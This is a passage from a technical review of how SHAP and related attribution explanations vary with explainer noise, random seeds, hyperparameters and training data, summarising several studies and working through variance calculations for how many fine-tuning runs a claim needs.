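Fixing the seed removes one source of variation, but it also removes the baseline for how much the attributions change with the seed alone. No type of hyperparameter had a much larger effect than the others, which would fit the idea that any change in training moves the attributions about as far as a new seed would. Testing that idea would require several seeds for at least some of the settings.

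These networks differ greatly from a fine-tuned language model. Each has 4,970 weights, while BERT-large has about 70,000 times as many, and they were trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the top 1% of the networks classified only 50% to 57% of images correctly. All four attribution methods use gradients, and the researchers set negative attributions to zero to make the methods comparable. They left Shapley values for later work. The result that seems most likely to apply to fine-tuned language models is the general one that hyperparameters can still change attributions among models whose predictions have become similar.

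### Varying the model and the explainer separately

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used the same tools to measure explainer noise and the effect of retraining. To measure the effect of retraining, they trained each model with different seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. To measure explainer noise, they explained one trained model with five explainer seeds, which gives ten pairs of explanations for each person in the test data. They tested decision trees, two kinds of tree ensemble and two kinds of neural network, one of them a transformer for tables.

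For tabular data, SHAP usually averages over a background sample of real cases, and the explainer seed determined which 100 cases were in it. The next table shows how often two explanations of the same transformer, for the same person, had different top features.

| Dataset | People | Features | Different top three | Different top feature | Usually the larger source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | Training |
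| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | Training |
| US income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given | Explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | Explainer |

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the SHAP values more than rerunning the explainer did, with exceptions for some kinds of model. On the two large datasets, rerunning the explainer caused more disagreement than retraining. A plausible reason is that models differ less when trained on more data, while the noise from a background sample of 100 cases doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Larger background samples reduce the disagreement. For the transformer on the Give Me Some Credit data, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%.

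The study does not fully separate disagreement caused by training from noise in the explainer. With ten features or fewer, the explainer could evaluate every subset of features, so the background sample was the main source of noise. The German credit data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets. The explainer evaluated at most 1,024 of them, and the seed did not control which ones, so some of the disagreement that the study attributes to training on that dataset may be explainer noise. When the researchers used all the training data as the background, disagreement on the diabetes data disappeared, but on the German credit data, 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks still had a different top three under most sampling methods.

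The transformer gave one applicant in the German credit data a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In five explanations of that prediction, the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and no feature was in the top three more than three times. A confident prediction can therefore have an unstable explanation, although explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions.

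### Small distances and large changes in rank

Hwang and colleagues also show that the choice of distance measure can hide this instability. They compared the distance between each pair of explanations with a threshold based on what random variation might produce. With the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset, even though the top three features often differed within those same pairs.

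The threshold explains part of the contrast. The researchers derived it by dividing a total of 0.4 at random among the features, which for ten features gives a distance of about 0.125. If one explanation assigns its entire 0.05 to a borrower's income and another assigns the same 0.05 to the borrower's age, they disagree completely, but the distance between them is only 0.07. In the Give Me Some Credit data, only 6.7% of borrowers get into serious difficulty with repayments. Most predicted probabilities, and the SHAP values that add up to them, are therefore probably small, and a distance needs to be compared with the size of those values.

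Rankings can also exaggerate disagreement. If two features have SHAP values of 0.050 and 0.049, a little noise will swap their ranks, but the swap matters little to a reader who sees both values. Reporting a distance relative to the size of the values, together with the overlap of the top features, guards against both errors.

### Explainer noise in text classifiers

For text, SHAP uses a mask token and needs no background sample, so there is no noise from choosing 100 cases. But a text has far more features than most tables, and an explainer that samples subsets of features can evaluate only a tiny share of the possible subsets. A further experiment by Hwang and colleagues hints that explanations of the same model may therefore disagree. On medical data with 278 features, two explanations of the same neural network had a different top feature in 34% to 38% of cases and a different top three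 in about 80%.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much explanations of fine-tuned language models vary with the explainer's random seed. They used two publicly available BERT models, one trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative and one trained on MNLI. They explained 500 texts per model with five different seeds, without changing the models. The table shows how well the explanations agreed across seeds for Kernel SHAP and for Shapley value sampling, which adds the words in random orders and averages their contributions.

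| Method | Rank correlation, reviews | Top five words shared, reviews | Rank correlation, MNLI | Top five words shared, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

With 200 samples, a common choice, two explanations of the same model's prediction for the same review shared about one of their top five words. Agreement was worse for longer texts, with a clear decline already at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can strongly affect a text's label, and that a small sample of masked texts often misses the combinations that would reveal this effect. More samples help but take longer. On a data-centre graphics processor, explaining one review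 took about 3 seconds with 200 samples and about 2 minutes with 8,000.

The average squared difference between explanations was again misleading. With only 25 samples, Kernel SHAP's squared difference on the reviews rounded to zero, but the rank correlation was 0.04. The regression probably had too few samples to separate the words' effects and gave every word a very small value.

### Why the noise has to be measured first

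These figures limit how much agreement any comparison of two models can find. If two identical copies of the review classifier were explained separately with 2,000 samples, their explanations would have a rank correlation of about 0.37. A researcher who retrained the model with a new learning rate and found the same correlation might conclude that the learning rate had greatly changed the explanations, even if it had no effect on them.

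The formula for measurement error gives a rough correction, which is to divide the observed correlation between two models' Shapley values by the explainer's repeat correlation. For example, if the exact values correlate at 0.66 and the repeat correlation is 0.37, the observed correlation will be about 0.66 × 0.37, or 0.24. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and the correction becomes unreliable when the repeat correlation is low, because a small error in it then changes the result a lot.

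Squared differences are simpler to correct because independent errors add. If the RMSE between two models is 0.016, and the RMSE between two explanations of the same model is 0.010, the part due to training is √(0.016² − 0.010²), or about 0.012. If both RMSEs were 0.016, there would be no evidence that training had changed anything.

Using the same explainer seed for both models reduces the problem. Kernel SHAP then evaluates both models on the same masked texts, so identical models get identical values. Because its estimates, like Shapley values, are linear in the model's outputs, the remaining noise is proportional to the difference between the models. However, the two models' values can share the same sampling error, so both may rank some words higher than an exact calculation would. A shared seed therefore helps detect a difference between models but does not make either model's explanation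 more accurate.

Some explainers don't use sampling. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same values for the same logistic regression model, while LIME adds sampling noise. Maeda and Lu used the partition explainer, which has almost no noise, so the disagreement they found between seeds is better evidence about training than a similar figure from Kernel SHAP with a few hundred samples would be.

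### Settings that repetition does not reveal

Repeating an explanation measures only the noise from random sampling, so it does not reveal shifts that the explainer's settings can cause every time. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which the background data is a k-means summary of the training data, made up of 100 typical cases, instead of a random sample. Repeated explanations then agree closely. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, 89% of them had a different top three from an explanation that used all the training data, compared with 6% for random samples. The summary changes what it means for a feature to be absent, so the SHAP values are stable but measure something slightly different.

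Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how the settings of seven attribution methods affect their explanations of image classifiers. For LIME, they varied the random seed and the number of patches into which the method divides an image. They scored each explanation by adding pixels back to a blank image, most important first, and recording how quickly the classifier recognised the object. Changing the number of patches caused 130.5 times as much variation in this score as changing the seed.

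That ratio overstates the difference for a single image because the researchers first averaged the scores over 1,735 images. Averaging cancels most of the random effect of a seed but preserves an effect that is the same in every image. If the seed's effects were independent across images and the number of patches had the same effect on all of them, the ratio for one image would be only about 3. Averaging can also hide instability, because average scores for a whole dataset barely change with the seed even when individual explanations do.

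Bansal and colleagues also found that, as these settings changed, explanation quality scores varied 2.4 times less, on average, for networks trained to ignore tiny pixel changes than for ordinary networks. A change in training can therefore change the amount of explainer noise as well as the attribution values, so researchers who compare two training recipes need to measure the noise for both.

For a fine-tuned language model, the explainer settings to check include the token that replaces hidden words, the limit on evaluations, how the explainer groups words, and whether it explains a probability or a logit. Using the same settings for every model makes a comparison fair, but the result may still depend on the settings chosen. Suppose a new learning rate appears to shift credit from "waste" to "money" when the explainer replaces hidden words with the mask token. If the shift disappears when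 the explainer deletes the words instead, it may reflect how the models trained at the two learning rates respond to mask tokens more than how they process reviews.

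## A simulation of researchers who choose different hyperparameter grids

In a neural network, the effect of a hyperparameter on SHAP values is hard to separate from the effect of the seed. Logistic regression avoids this problem because a given dataset and penalty strength have only one best solution. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to cancer data, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 data splits. It then simulated researchers who search different ranges of penalty strengths and report the genes with the highest attribution values.

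### How the penalty shares weight among correlated genes

The models use the activity of 1,000 genes to predict whether a tissue sample comes from a tumour or from normal tissue beside one. A logistic regression multiplies each gene's activity by a coefficient and adds the results to get the log-odds of a tumour. A gene's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its activity in the patient and its average activity, so the SHAP value changes only if the coefficient does.

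L2 regularisation, also called ridge, discourages large coefficients. The model minimises

$$\text{error}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where β is the list of coefficients and λ is the strength of the penalty. Bensmail reports *C*, which is the inverse of the strength, so a small *C* means a strong penalty.

The ridge penalty squares the coefficients, so it is smaller when two variables share the weight than when one has all of it. Coefficients of 1 and 0 add 1 to the sum of squares, while 0.5 and 0.5 add 0.5. If two genes always have the same activity, both choices give the same predictions, but the equal split has the smaller penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that identical variables get identical coefficients and that the penalty pulls the coefficients of correlated variables towards each other.

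The arithmetic is simplest in linear regression. Suppose genes 1 and 2 have a correlation ρ of 0.9, gene 3 is uncorrelated with both, and the unpenalized coefficients are 1, 0 and 0.3. If *k* is λ divided by the number of examples, the penalty multiplies the sum of the first two coefficients by (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + *k*) and their difference by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + *k*), so the difference shrinks much faster than the sum.

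| Penalty, *k* | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.297 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.150 |

Gene 2 overtakes gene 3 at the strongest penalty. Yet the predictions at *k* = 0.01 and *k* = 1 have a correlation of 0.98, so a researcher who looked only at the predictions would hardly notice the difference.

When Bensmail's cancer models used 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of genes instead of the genes themselves, their explanations became nearly identical at every penalty strength. This fits the theory that correlation between genes causes the differences in the models, but the compression also discarded much of the data, which could have had the same effect.

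### Strong and weak penalties

*C* ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. Within each split, all 100 models were trained on the same patients, and Bensmail explained the models on the same 200 held-out patients, chosen because they were hard for another model to classify. A model's explanation is its average attribution values over those 200 patients.

Only *C* can explain why the SHAP values differ within a split, because each value of *C* has one best solution, every fit converged well within its iteration limit, and SHAP adds no sampling noise for logistic regression. In the earlier notation, *E* is zero and all the variation is in *T*, the part that would recur if someone repeated the training. Bensmail also used LIME, which adds some noise.

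A clustering algorithm divided the models in each split into a strongly and a weakly regularised group, with the boundary usually near *C* = 0.08. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and the groups differed by 0.21 percentage points, about an eighth of the average error rate. The two groups are equally accurate by the one-point tolerance that Bensmail adopted, but the difference is not just chance, because the strongly regularised group was more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits.

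Their explanations ranked different genes highest. Under LIME, the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly regularised group's average explanation in 73 of the 100 splits, and never in the top 50 of the weakly regularised group's. CCK was in the top 50 for the weakly regularised group in 87 splits and for the strongly regularised group in 2. But Bensmail's overlap figures imply that the most strongly and most weakly regularised models share about 34 of their top 50 genes under LIME and 35 under SHAP.

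The explanations changed gradually as *C* rose, and about 90% of the change had occurred by *C* = 1. The two groups are therefore parts of a continuous path. The clustering algorithm also found about two groups when Bensmail shuffled the labels, so the number of groups is not evidence of two distinct kinds of model.

The genes specific to strong regularisation were more consistent markers of cancer. Ten of the 12 most distinctive ones differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most of the hospitals and other sites that supplied samples, compared with five of 12 for weak regularisation. Ridge theory offers a possible reason: a very strong penalty makes each coefficient roughly proportional to that gene's own association with the outcome, regardless of the other genes, while a weak penalty can give a gene a large coefficient because it corrects for others. Bensmail cautions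 that a gene that is a good marker does not necessarily explain the biology better.

### Simulating the choice of grid

Researchers usually don't know the best penalty in advance, so they try a grid of values. By default, scikit-learn's widely used *LogisticRegressionCV* tries ten values of *C*, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 (strong regularisation) to 10,000 (weak regularisation).

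Each simulated researcher draws ten of the 100 splits and takes the models fitted at ten values of *C* on each. The researcher scales the 100 models' explanations to the same length, averages them and reports the 50 genes with the largest averages, ignoring sign. The simulation reuses the models that Bensmail fitted, so it tests only how the choice of models to average affects the reported genes.

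*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes training 200 sets of boosted trees with randomly chosen hyperparameters and averaging their SHAP values, to make the rankings of correlated features more stable. Bensmail's simulation raises the question of whether even a stable average depends on the range of hyperparameters the researcher samples.

Bensmail moved a grid of fixed width along the path and simulated 50 researchers at each of seven positions. For each panel of 50 genes that a researcher reported, Bensmail found which of the 100 models the researcher had averaged had the most of the panel's genes in its own top 50. The panel's provenance is the share of its genes that appear in that model's top 50. For LIME, the table shows this closest model's *C* and how many of the genes specific to each end of the path the panels recovered.

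| Centre of grid | Median *C* of closest model | Strong-penalty genes recovered (of 11) | Weak-penalty genes recovered (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 0.0046 | 67% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 17% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across all 350 simulated researchers, the centre of the grid and the *C* of the closest model had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.92 under LIME and 0.89 under SHAP. Some correlation is expected because the closest model must come from the researcher's own grid. Picking a model at random from each grid would give a correlation of about 0.7. The last two columns are better evidence that the grid matters, although the final one covers only four genes.

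Bensmail then asked which genes the researchers would study further. Each researcher used the same splits to make two shortlists of the top ten genes, one from a grid centred at 0.01 and one from a grid centred at 10. The two lists shared 6.8 genes on average. When the researchers first set aside 25 genes that rank highly at both ends of the path, the lists shared only 2.4, although the average accuracy of the models in the two grids differed by 0.06 percentage points.

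These two grids are an extreme comparison because they barely overlap. Two grids of different widths that both covered the transition gave shortlists with 9.1 genes in common on average, or 7.9 after removing the 25. Two researchers who both search a wide range are therefore likely to report similar genes.

### Panels that match no single model

For the standard grid, from *C* = 0.01 to 10, average provenance was 0.82 under LIME and 0.84 under SHAP, so the closest model contained on average 41 of the panel's 50 genes under LIME and 42 under SHAP. This model was typically much more strongly regularised than one at the middle of the grid, with a median *C* of 0.0215 compared with 0.316.

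The top genes by average can also be a set that no single model ranks at the top. Suppose one model gives genes 1 to 4 the values 6, 3, 4 and 0, and another gives them 3, 6, 0 and 4. The first model's top two are genes 1 and 3, and the second's are genes 2 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 4.5, 2 and 2, so the top two by average are genes 1 and 2, which are not the top two in either model.

To measure this, Bensmail identified 18 genes specific to strong regularisation and four specific to weak regularisation, and calculated the share of each set that a panel contained. A panel's joint coverage is the smaller of the two shares. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the panel had higher joint coverage than any of the 100 models they had averaged. Median joint coverage was 67% for the panels and 56% for the best single models, a difference of only about two genes (12 versus 10 of the 18).

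Even so, the researchers tested the accuracy of only the individual models. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's output, the averages they reported within each split describe a combined model that nobody in the simulation built or tested.

Selecting genes by how often they recur does not solve the problem. Bensmail also tried keeping only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of a researcher's models. Under LIME, this gave panels of about 24 genes, and for each panel, at least one fitted model contained all of its genes. But the panels included none of the 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties. Only one of the ten grid points was in that part of the path, so those genes could not reach the 70% threshold.

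### Twenty refits on resampled data

The second study reconstructs an analysis from *Integration of machine learning and genome-scale metabolic modeling identifies multi-omics biomarkers* (Lewis and Kemp, 2021). Lewis and Kemp trained boosted trees on data from 915 patients to predict whether tumours resist radiation, and ranked genes by their average absolute SHAP values. Bensmail rebuilt the dataset, with 22,835 genes, and refitted the model on 20 random resamples of the patients. Bensmail constructed the averaged panel differently from the list that Lewis and Kemp published.

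The refits' AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random resistant tumour above a random sensitive one, ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. With 183 patients in each test set, chance alone could produce about that much spread. But on average, two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes.

Each refit used different test patients, so Bensmail checked whether the patients or the models caused the disagreement. When one model was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients, the resulting lists shared about 47 of 50 genes, but when two models were explained on the same 40 patients, the lists shared only about ten, so the models were the main cause. Caraker and colleagues did not include this control when they compared fixed and changing data splits.

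The closest refit has only 23 of the averaged panel's 50 genes in its own top 50. On average, a gene in the panel appears in the top 50 of 7.4 of the 20 refits, and none appears in all 20. The averaged panel therefore matches its models much less closely than the logistic regression panels matched theirs. A second reconstruction, from a differently processed version of the data, gave similar results.

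The resampling does not isolate the training data the way the first study isolates *C*, because Lewis and Kemp's method includes a search for good hyperparameters. If each refit repeated that search, as Bensmail's description suggests, the refits could differ in their hyperparameters as well as their patients.

The higher agreement between longer lists is misleading. With 500 genes per list, two refits shared about 366, but the closest refit contained only 140 of the averaged panel's 500. Bensmail attributes the agreement to the length of the lists, but two random lists of 500 from 22,835 genes would share only about 11. More likely, each set of trees uses far fewer than 500 genes, and the rest of each list consists of genes with a SHAP value of zero. If the software breaks ties in a fixed order, these would be mostly the same genes every time.

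### Changing only the seed

Bensmail also trained a neural network and boosted trees on the original task of telling tumours from normal tissue, with fixed hyperparameters and 100 seeds on each of the 100 splits. Bensmail compared pairs of explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if their attribution values are in the same proportions and −1 if they are in the same proportions but with every sign reversed.

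The boosted trees' SHAP explanations were almost the same every time, with an average similarity of 0.98. Most of the genes specific to strongly regularised logistic regression also ranked consistently high in the boosted trees, so those genes are not just a product of the L2 penalty. The contrast with the radiation study shows that the stability of boosted trees varies between problems. The tumour data have about ten times as many patients and far fewer genes than the radiation data, and the task is easier.

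For the neural network, the average similarity was 0.86. Most runs agreed well, but in 79 of the 100 splits, a small group of runs (about three of the 100 on average) had largely reversed SHAP values. LIME did not separate out such a group. The reversal may come from how Bensmail applied SHAP rather than from a real difference in how these networks classify patients. The network gives each class a score, and the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, but Bensmail applied SHAP to just one of them. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, but if that amount varies with gene activity, it can alter or even reverse the SHAP values.

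Many fine-tuned text classifiers also output one score per class, so researchers who explain a single score could get the same spurious disagreement between runs. They can avoid this by explaining the probability or, with two classes, the difference between the scores.

Excluding the reversed runs, a new seed changed the network's SHAP values about as much, on average, as a new penalty changed the logistic regression's. The networks' SHAP similarity was about 0.93. Bensmail's figures imply an average of about 0.94 among the 100 logistic regressions in a split, although *C* varied by a factor of a million. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of model, and Bensmail did not vary both the seed and the hyperparameters of either one.

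### Applying the results to fine-tuned language models

The study is strong evidence that changing a hyperparameter alone can change SHAP values. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in language models, partly because fine-tuning has no single optimum that a run is certain to reach.

Even in logistic regression, the penalty determines the result only if the optimiser reaches the minimum. Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024), in *Optimizer's dilemma*, used two optimisers to train models that predict mutations in 84 cancer genes. They used an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients and can set many of them to exactly zero. Models from the two optimisers performed about equally well overall. One optimiser usually kept fewer than 2,500 of about 16,100 features, but the best models from the other, stochastic gradient descent, mostly kept many more. Stochastic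 gradient descent, which adjusts the weights batch by batch as fine-tuning does, also needed a well-chosen learning rate.

Weight decay is the closest equivalent of *C* in fine-tuning, but it hardly changes the weights in a run as short as Maeda and Lu's. Dropout may matter more. Hastie shows that in linear regression with standardised features, switching off a share φ of the inputs has the same average effect as an L2 penalty with *k* = φ/(1 − φ). The usual dropout rate of 0.1 gives a *k* of 0.11, close to the value in the third row of the three-gene table, where gene 2 already has nearly a quarter of the weight it shares with gene 1. But dropout in BERT switches off internal signals, and sharing weight among those signals does not necessarily spread SHAP values across redundant words.

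Weight decay and dropout interact with the learning rate and other settings, so there may be no equivalent of Bensmail's path, on which one number predicts how the explanation will change. A grid of learning rates could still influence which words a researcher reports, but most researchers explain only the most accurate model from a grid. Bensmail did not test how often selecting a model this way would lead to one set of genes or the other.

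Words also differ from genes as features. Every patient has a value for the same 1,000 genes, so Bensmail could average attributions over 200 patients. Most words appear in only a few texts, and a word's effect depends on its context. The nearest equivalent of a gene panel is a list of words with high average SHAP values over many texts, like Maeda and Lu's list of words associated with girls or boys, rather than the explanation of a single text.

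Rankings could also be more sensitive in a short text. Caraker and colleagues show that if the SHAP values of *m* features add up to a fixed total and vary equally, the difference between any two of them has *m*/(*m* − 1) times the variance it would have if they varied independently. The variance doubles for two redundant words whose SHAP values have a fixed sum, but rises by only 1% in a group of 100 correlated genes.

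## What a single training run can support

Each of Bensmail's simulated researchers had 100 fitted models to average. Researchers who fine-tune language models often have only one, and whether its SHAP values are enough evidence depends on the kind of claim they want to make.

### How often researchers repeat training

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) searched an archive of language-processing research for articles that mention both "random seed" and "neural network", and classified 85 published between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed, and another 24 compared methods over several seeds but varied nothing else. Bethard calls both practices risky. The other 37 used several seeds to select the best model, combine models or measure sensitivity to the seed, which Bethard considers safe. Of the 61 articles that used more than one seed, only 36 used them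 to see how much results varied. The true share of articles using a single seed is probably higher, because the search missed articles that never mention a seed.

Bethard's objection to varying only the seed also applies to SHAP values. A method such as fine-tuning BERT can produce a different model for each combination of seed and other hyperparameters, and runs that differ only in their seed are a small, biased sample of those models. For researchers who want the best possible model, Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter, but Jordan's experiments with image classifiers suggest that the seed chosen this way often did best by chance.

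Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers that propose improvements to LoRA. Of these, 46 used one fixed learning rate, and only one paper considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. When they tuned ordinary LoRA and nine of its variants in the same way, the best scores were within one or two percentage points of each other. For one model, the best learning rates of two methods differed tenfold. Some of the published improvements may therefore come from a learning rate that happened to suit the new method.

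*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) counted how often researchers repeated their experiments. Repetitions ranged from one, the most common choice (26 studies), to 100 (six studies). Of 83 cases with some repetition, including training on different parts of the data in turn, only 32 reported how much the results varied. The rest almost always reported only an average, even though the researchers had the numbers to show the spread.

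*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* covers 415 papers that address randomness. Of these, 254 only acknowledge the problem, for example by averaging several runs, and 161 study it in more detail. The survey included only such papers, so it can't show how many papers ignore randomness. It also doesn't show how often researchers retrain a model before publishing its SHAP values.

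*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), on language models for time series, reports one training run per configuration, with 42 as the base seed. It states that its confidence intervals, which come from differences between individual test requests, do not describe variation across training runs. The two kinds of uncertainty can differ a lot in size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the choice of 1,000 test questions implied a margin of error of 3.4 points either way, while three runs that differed only in their seed spanned 7.7 points. An interval around a word's average SHAP value also leaves out variation across training runs if it comes from many texts but only one model.

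### Three kinds of claim

Suppose that SHAP gives the word "narrator" a high value in one of Maeda and Lu's exam questions. A researcher could draw three conclusions:

- **About this trained model:** its prediction for this question depended heavily on "narrator".
- **About the training procedure:** models fine-tuned this way on these data tend to rely on "narrator".
- **About the data or the world:** exam questions about narrators favour girls over boys of equal ability.

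A single training run can support a claim about the model it produced. Retraining would produce a different model, whose SHAP values are irrelevant to how the first one works. But the researcher still has to check for explainer noise by running the explainer several times on the same model.

Müller and colleagues found that a default number of samples can make Kernel SHAP explanations unreliable. They repeated explanations of 20 news classifiers with different numbers of samples. At 25 samples, the default in the software library they used, two explanations of the same prediction were about 65,000 apart on average, even though the models output probabilities. At 300 samples, the average distance was just under 1. The distance at 25 samples was probably so large because the regression again had too few samples for texts averaging 43 words. On some datasets, equally accurate models needed different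 numbers of samples, so Müller and colleagues recommend choosing the number separately for each model.

A researcher can quickly repeat the explanation of one decision, even when explaining a whole test set is slow. In one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case, so five explanations of one case would take less than a minute. The researcher should also replace the word and check whether the prediction changes as expected, as Maeda and Lu did.

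One defence of SHAP is that attributions should differ when models differ. If two trained models reach the same prediction by relying on different words, identical SHAP values would misdescribe at least one of them. Even Caraker and colleagues, who proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, accept that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. This defence supports claims about a particular trained model. A loan applicant can get a correct account of why the bank's model rejected the application, even if a retrained model would have rejected it for other reasons.

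The same defence does not work for claims about the training procedure, because anyone who makes it accepts that the model from the next run may rely on other words. It does not work for claims about the world either, because the seed that a researcher chose can't affect whether questions about narrators favour girls.

A single training run can still support claims about how two particular models differ. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should explain the change itself. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical chatbot recommends immediate help in 90% of urgent cases before a change to its prompt and in 20% afterwards. A list of the words that affect the chatbot's answers after the change can't show whether those words already affected them before. The paper also calls for placebo controls,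 which separate the effect of a specific change from general drift.

A natural control for fine-tuning is another run on the old data with a new seed. If that run shifts SHAP credit from "waste" to "money" as often as training on the new data does, there is no evidence that the new data caused the shift. Wich and colleagues did not include this control when they compared politically biased training data.

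Claims about the training procedure require repeated runs, and claims about the world require further evidence because every run may rely on the same misleading cue, like the surgical ink in the skin cancer images. To test whether the word "narrator" matters to students, researchers could rewrite the questions without it and give both versions to comparable groups. SHAP values that recur across runs would help them decide which words to test first.

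### Separating seed, hyperparameters and data

Which parts of training to repeat depends on which procedure the claim covers. A simple way to see this is to write a token's SHAP value in one run as

$$a = \mu + S + H + D$$

Here μ is the average over all the runs that the claim covers, and *S*, *H* and *D* are the effects of the seed, the hyperparameters and the training sample. Each effect averages zero. If the effects are independent, their variances add.

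As an illustration, suppose the variances are 0.4 for the seed, 0.2 for the hyperparameters and 0.2 for the data. The table shows how much variance remains after averaging several runs.

| Runs averaged | Seed | Hyperparameters | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ten seeds, one setting, one training sample | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited seeds, one setting, one training sample | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
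| Ten seeds and ten settings, one training sample | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Ten runs that vary all three independently | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Ten runs that vary everything leave less than a fifth of the variance left by ten seeds under one setting, and they take about the same amount of computation. Adding seeds beyond the first ten hardly helps. Researchers can't see this from the Spearman-Brown formula when they apply it to runs that differ only in their seed, because the formula then counts *H* and *D* as signal.

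The calculation assumes that the effects do not interact, although seeds and training samples clearly did in earlier experiments. Interactions affect the rows differently. Averaging ten independent runs divides the total variance by ten, whatever its source. But if all ten runs share the same setting and training sample, averaging does not reduce the interaction between those two. If that interaction had a variance of 0.1, it would raise the total from 0.44 to 0.54 for runs that share both, but only from 0.08 to 0.09 for independent runs.

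The researcher also needs to justify the range of hyperparameters. Including learning rates at which training often fails would increase the variance of *H* and mix the SHAP values of failed models into the average. A very narrow range would make the values look more stable than they are. It is reasonable to include the settings that the researcher would have been willing to use, such as all those that pass an accuracy threshold fixed in advance. If the claim is only about one published recipe, its settings are part of μ, and only the seed and the data need to vary. Averages over many settings also share a problem that Bensmail found, which is that the resulting list of top features may match no single model.

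New training samples are often hard to get. Bootstrapping reuses the examples a researcher already has, so it can't show what would change with other annotators or another source of texts.

Fine-tuning runs also usually start from the same pretrained model, which was trained with its own random seed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. The variance of the scores across 25 pretrained models, all fine-tuned with the same seed, was within 20% of the variance across 125 runs that also varied the fine-tuning seed. The fine-tuning seed may still matter, because the same seed can lead to a different outcome when the pretrained weights differ. If pretraining contributed a variance of 0.1 to the SHAP values, the 0.08 in the last row would become 0.18, and more fine-tuning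 runs from one pretrained model would not reduce the added 0.1.

Researchers can estimate these variances by training, for example, three seeds at each of four settings. The variation within each setting gives the seed variance. Subtracting a third of the seed variance from the variance of the four settings' averages gives the hyperparameter variance. With the variances above, those averages should have a variance of 0.2 + 0.4/3, or about 0.33. Four settings give only a rough estimate for a single token, but pooling many tokens helps if a setting affects different tokens differently.

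### How many runs a comparison needs

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of language models adapted to speech, gives a rule that the difference between two single runs should exceed 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2, where the √2 accounts for random error in both runs.

In the example above, σ is √0.4, or 0.63, so the SHAP values of two single runs would have to differ by 1.75. The typical difference between two hyperparameter settings is only √(2 × 0.2), or 0.63. A researcher who trained once at each of two learning rates would therefore usually miss the effect of the learning rate, or mistake the effect of the seed for it. To detect a difference *d* with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds needed for each setting is about

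$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

which comes to 16 when *d* is 0.63. The formula assumes that σ is known. When a researcher estimates σ from a handful of runs, the result is only a rough guide.

Three runs per setting are common but support few formal tests. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each, using a rank-based test. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided *p*-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

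### Remedies and their costs

A researcher can compute averages, intervals and partial rankings from the same set of repeated runs, so most of the computation goes into training the models. Each method lets the researcher report something different.

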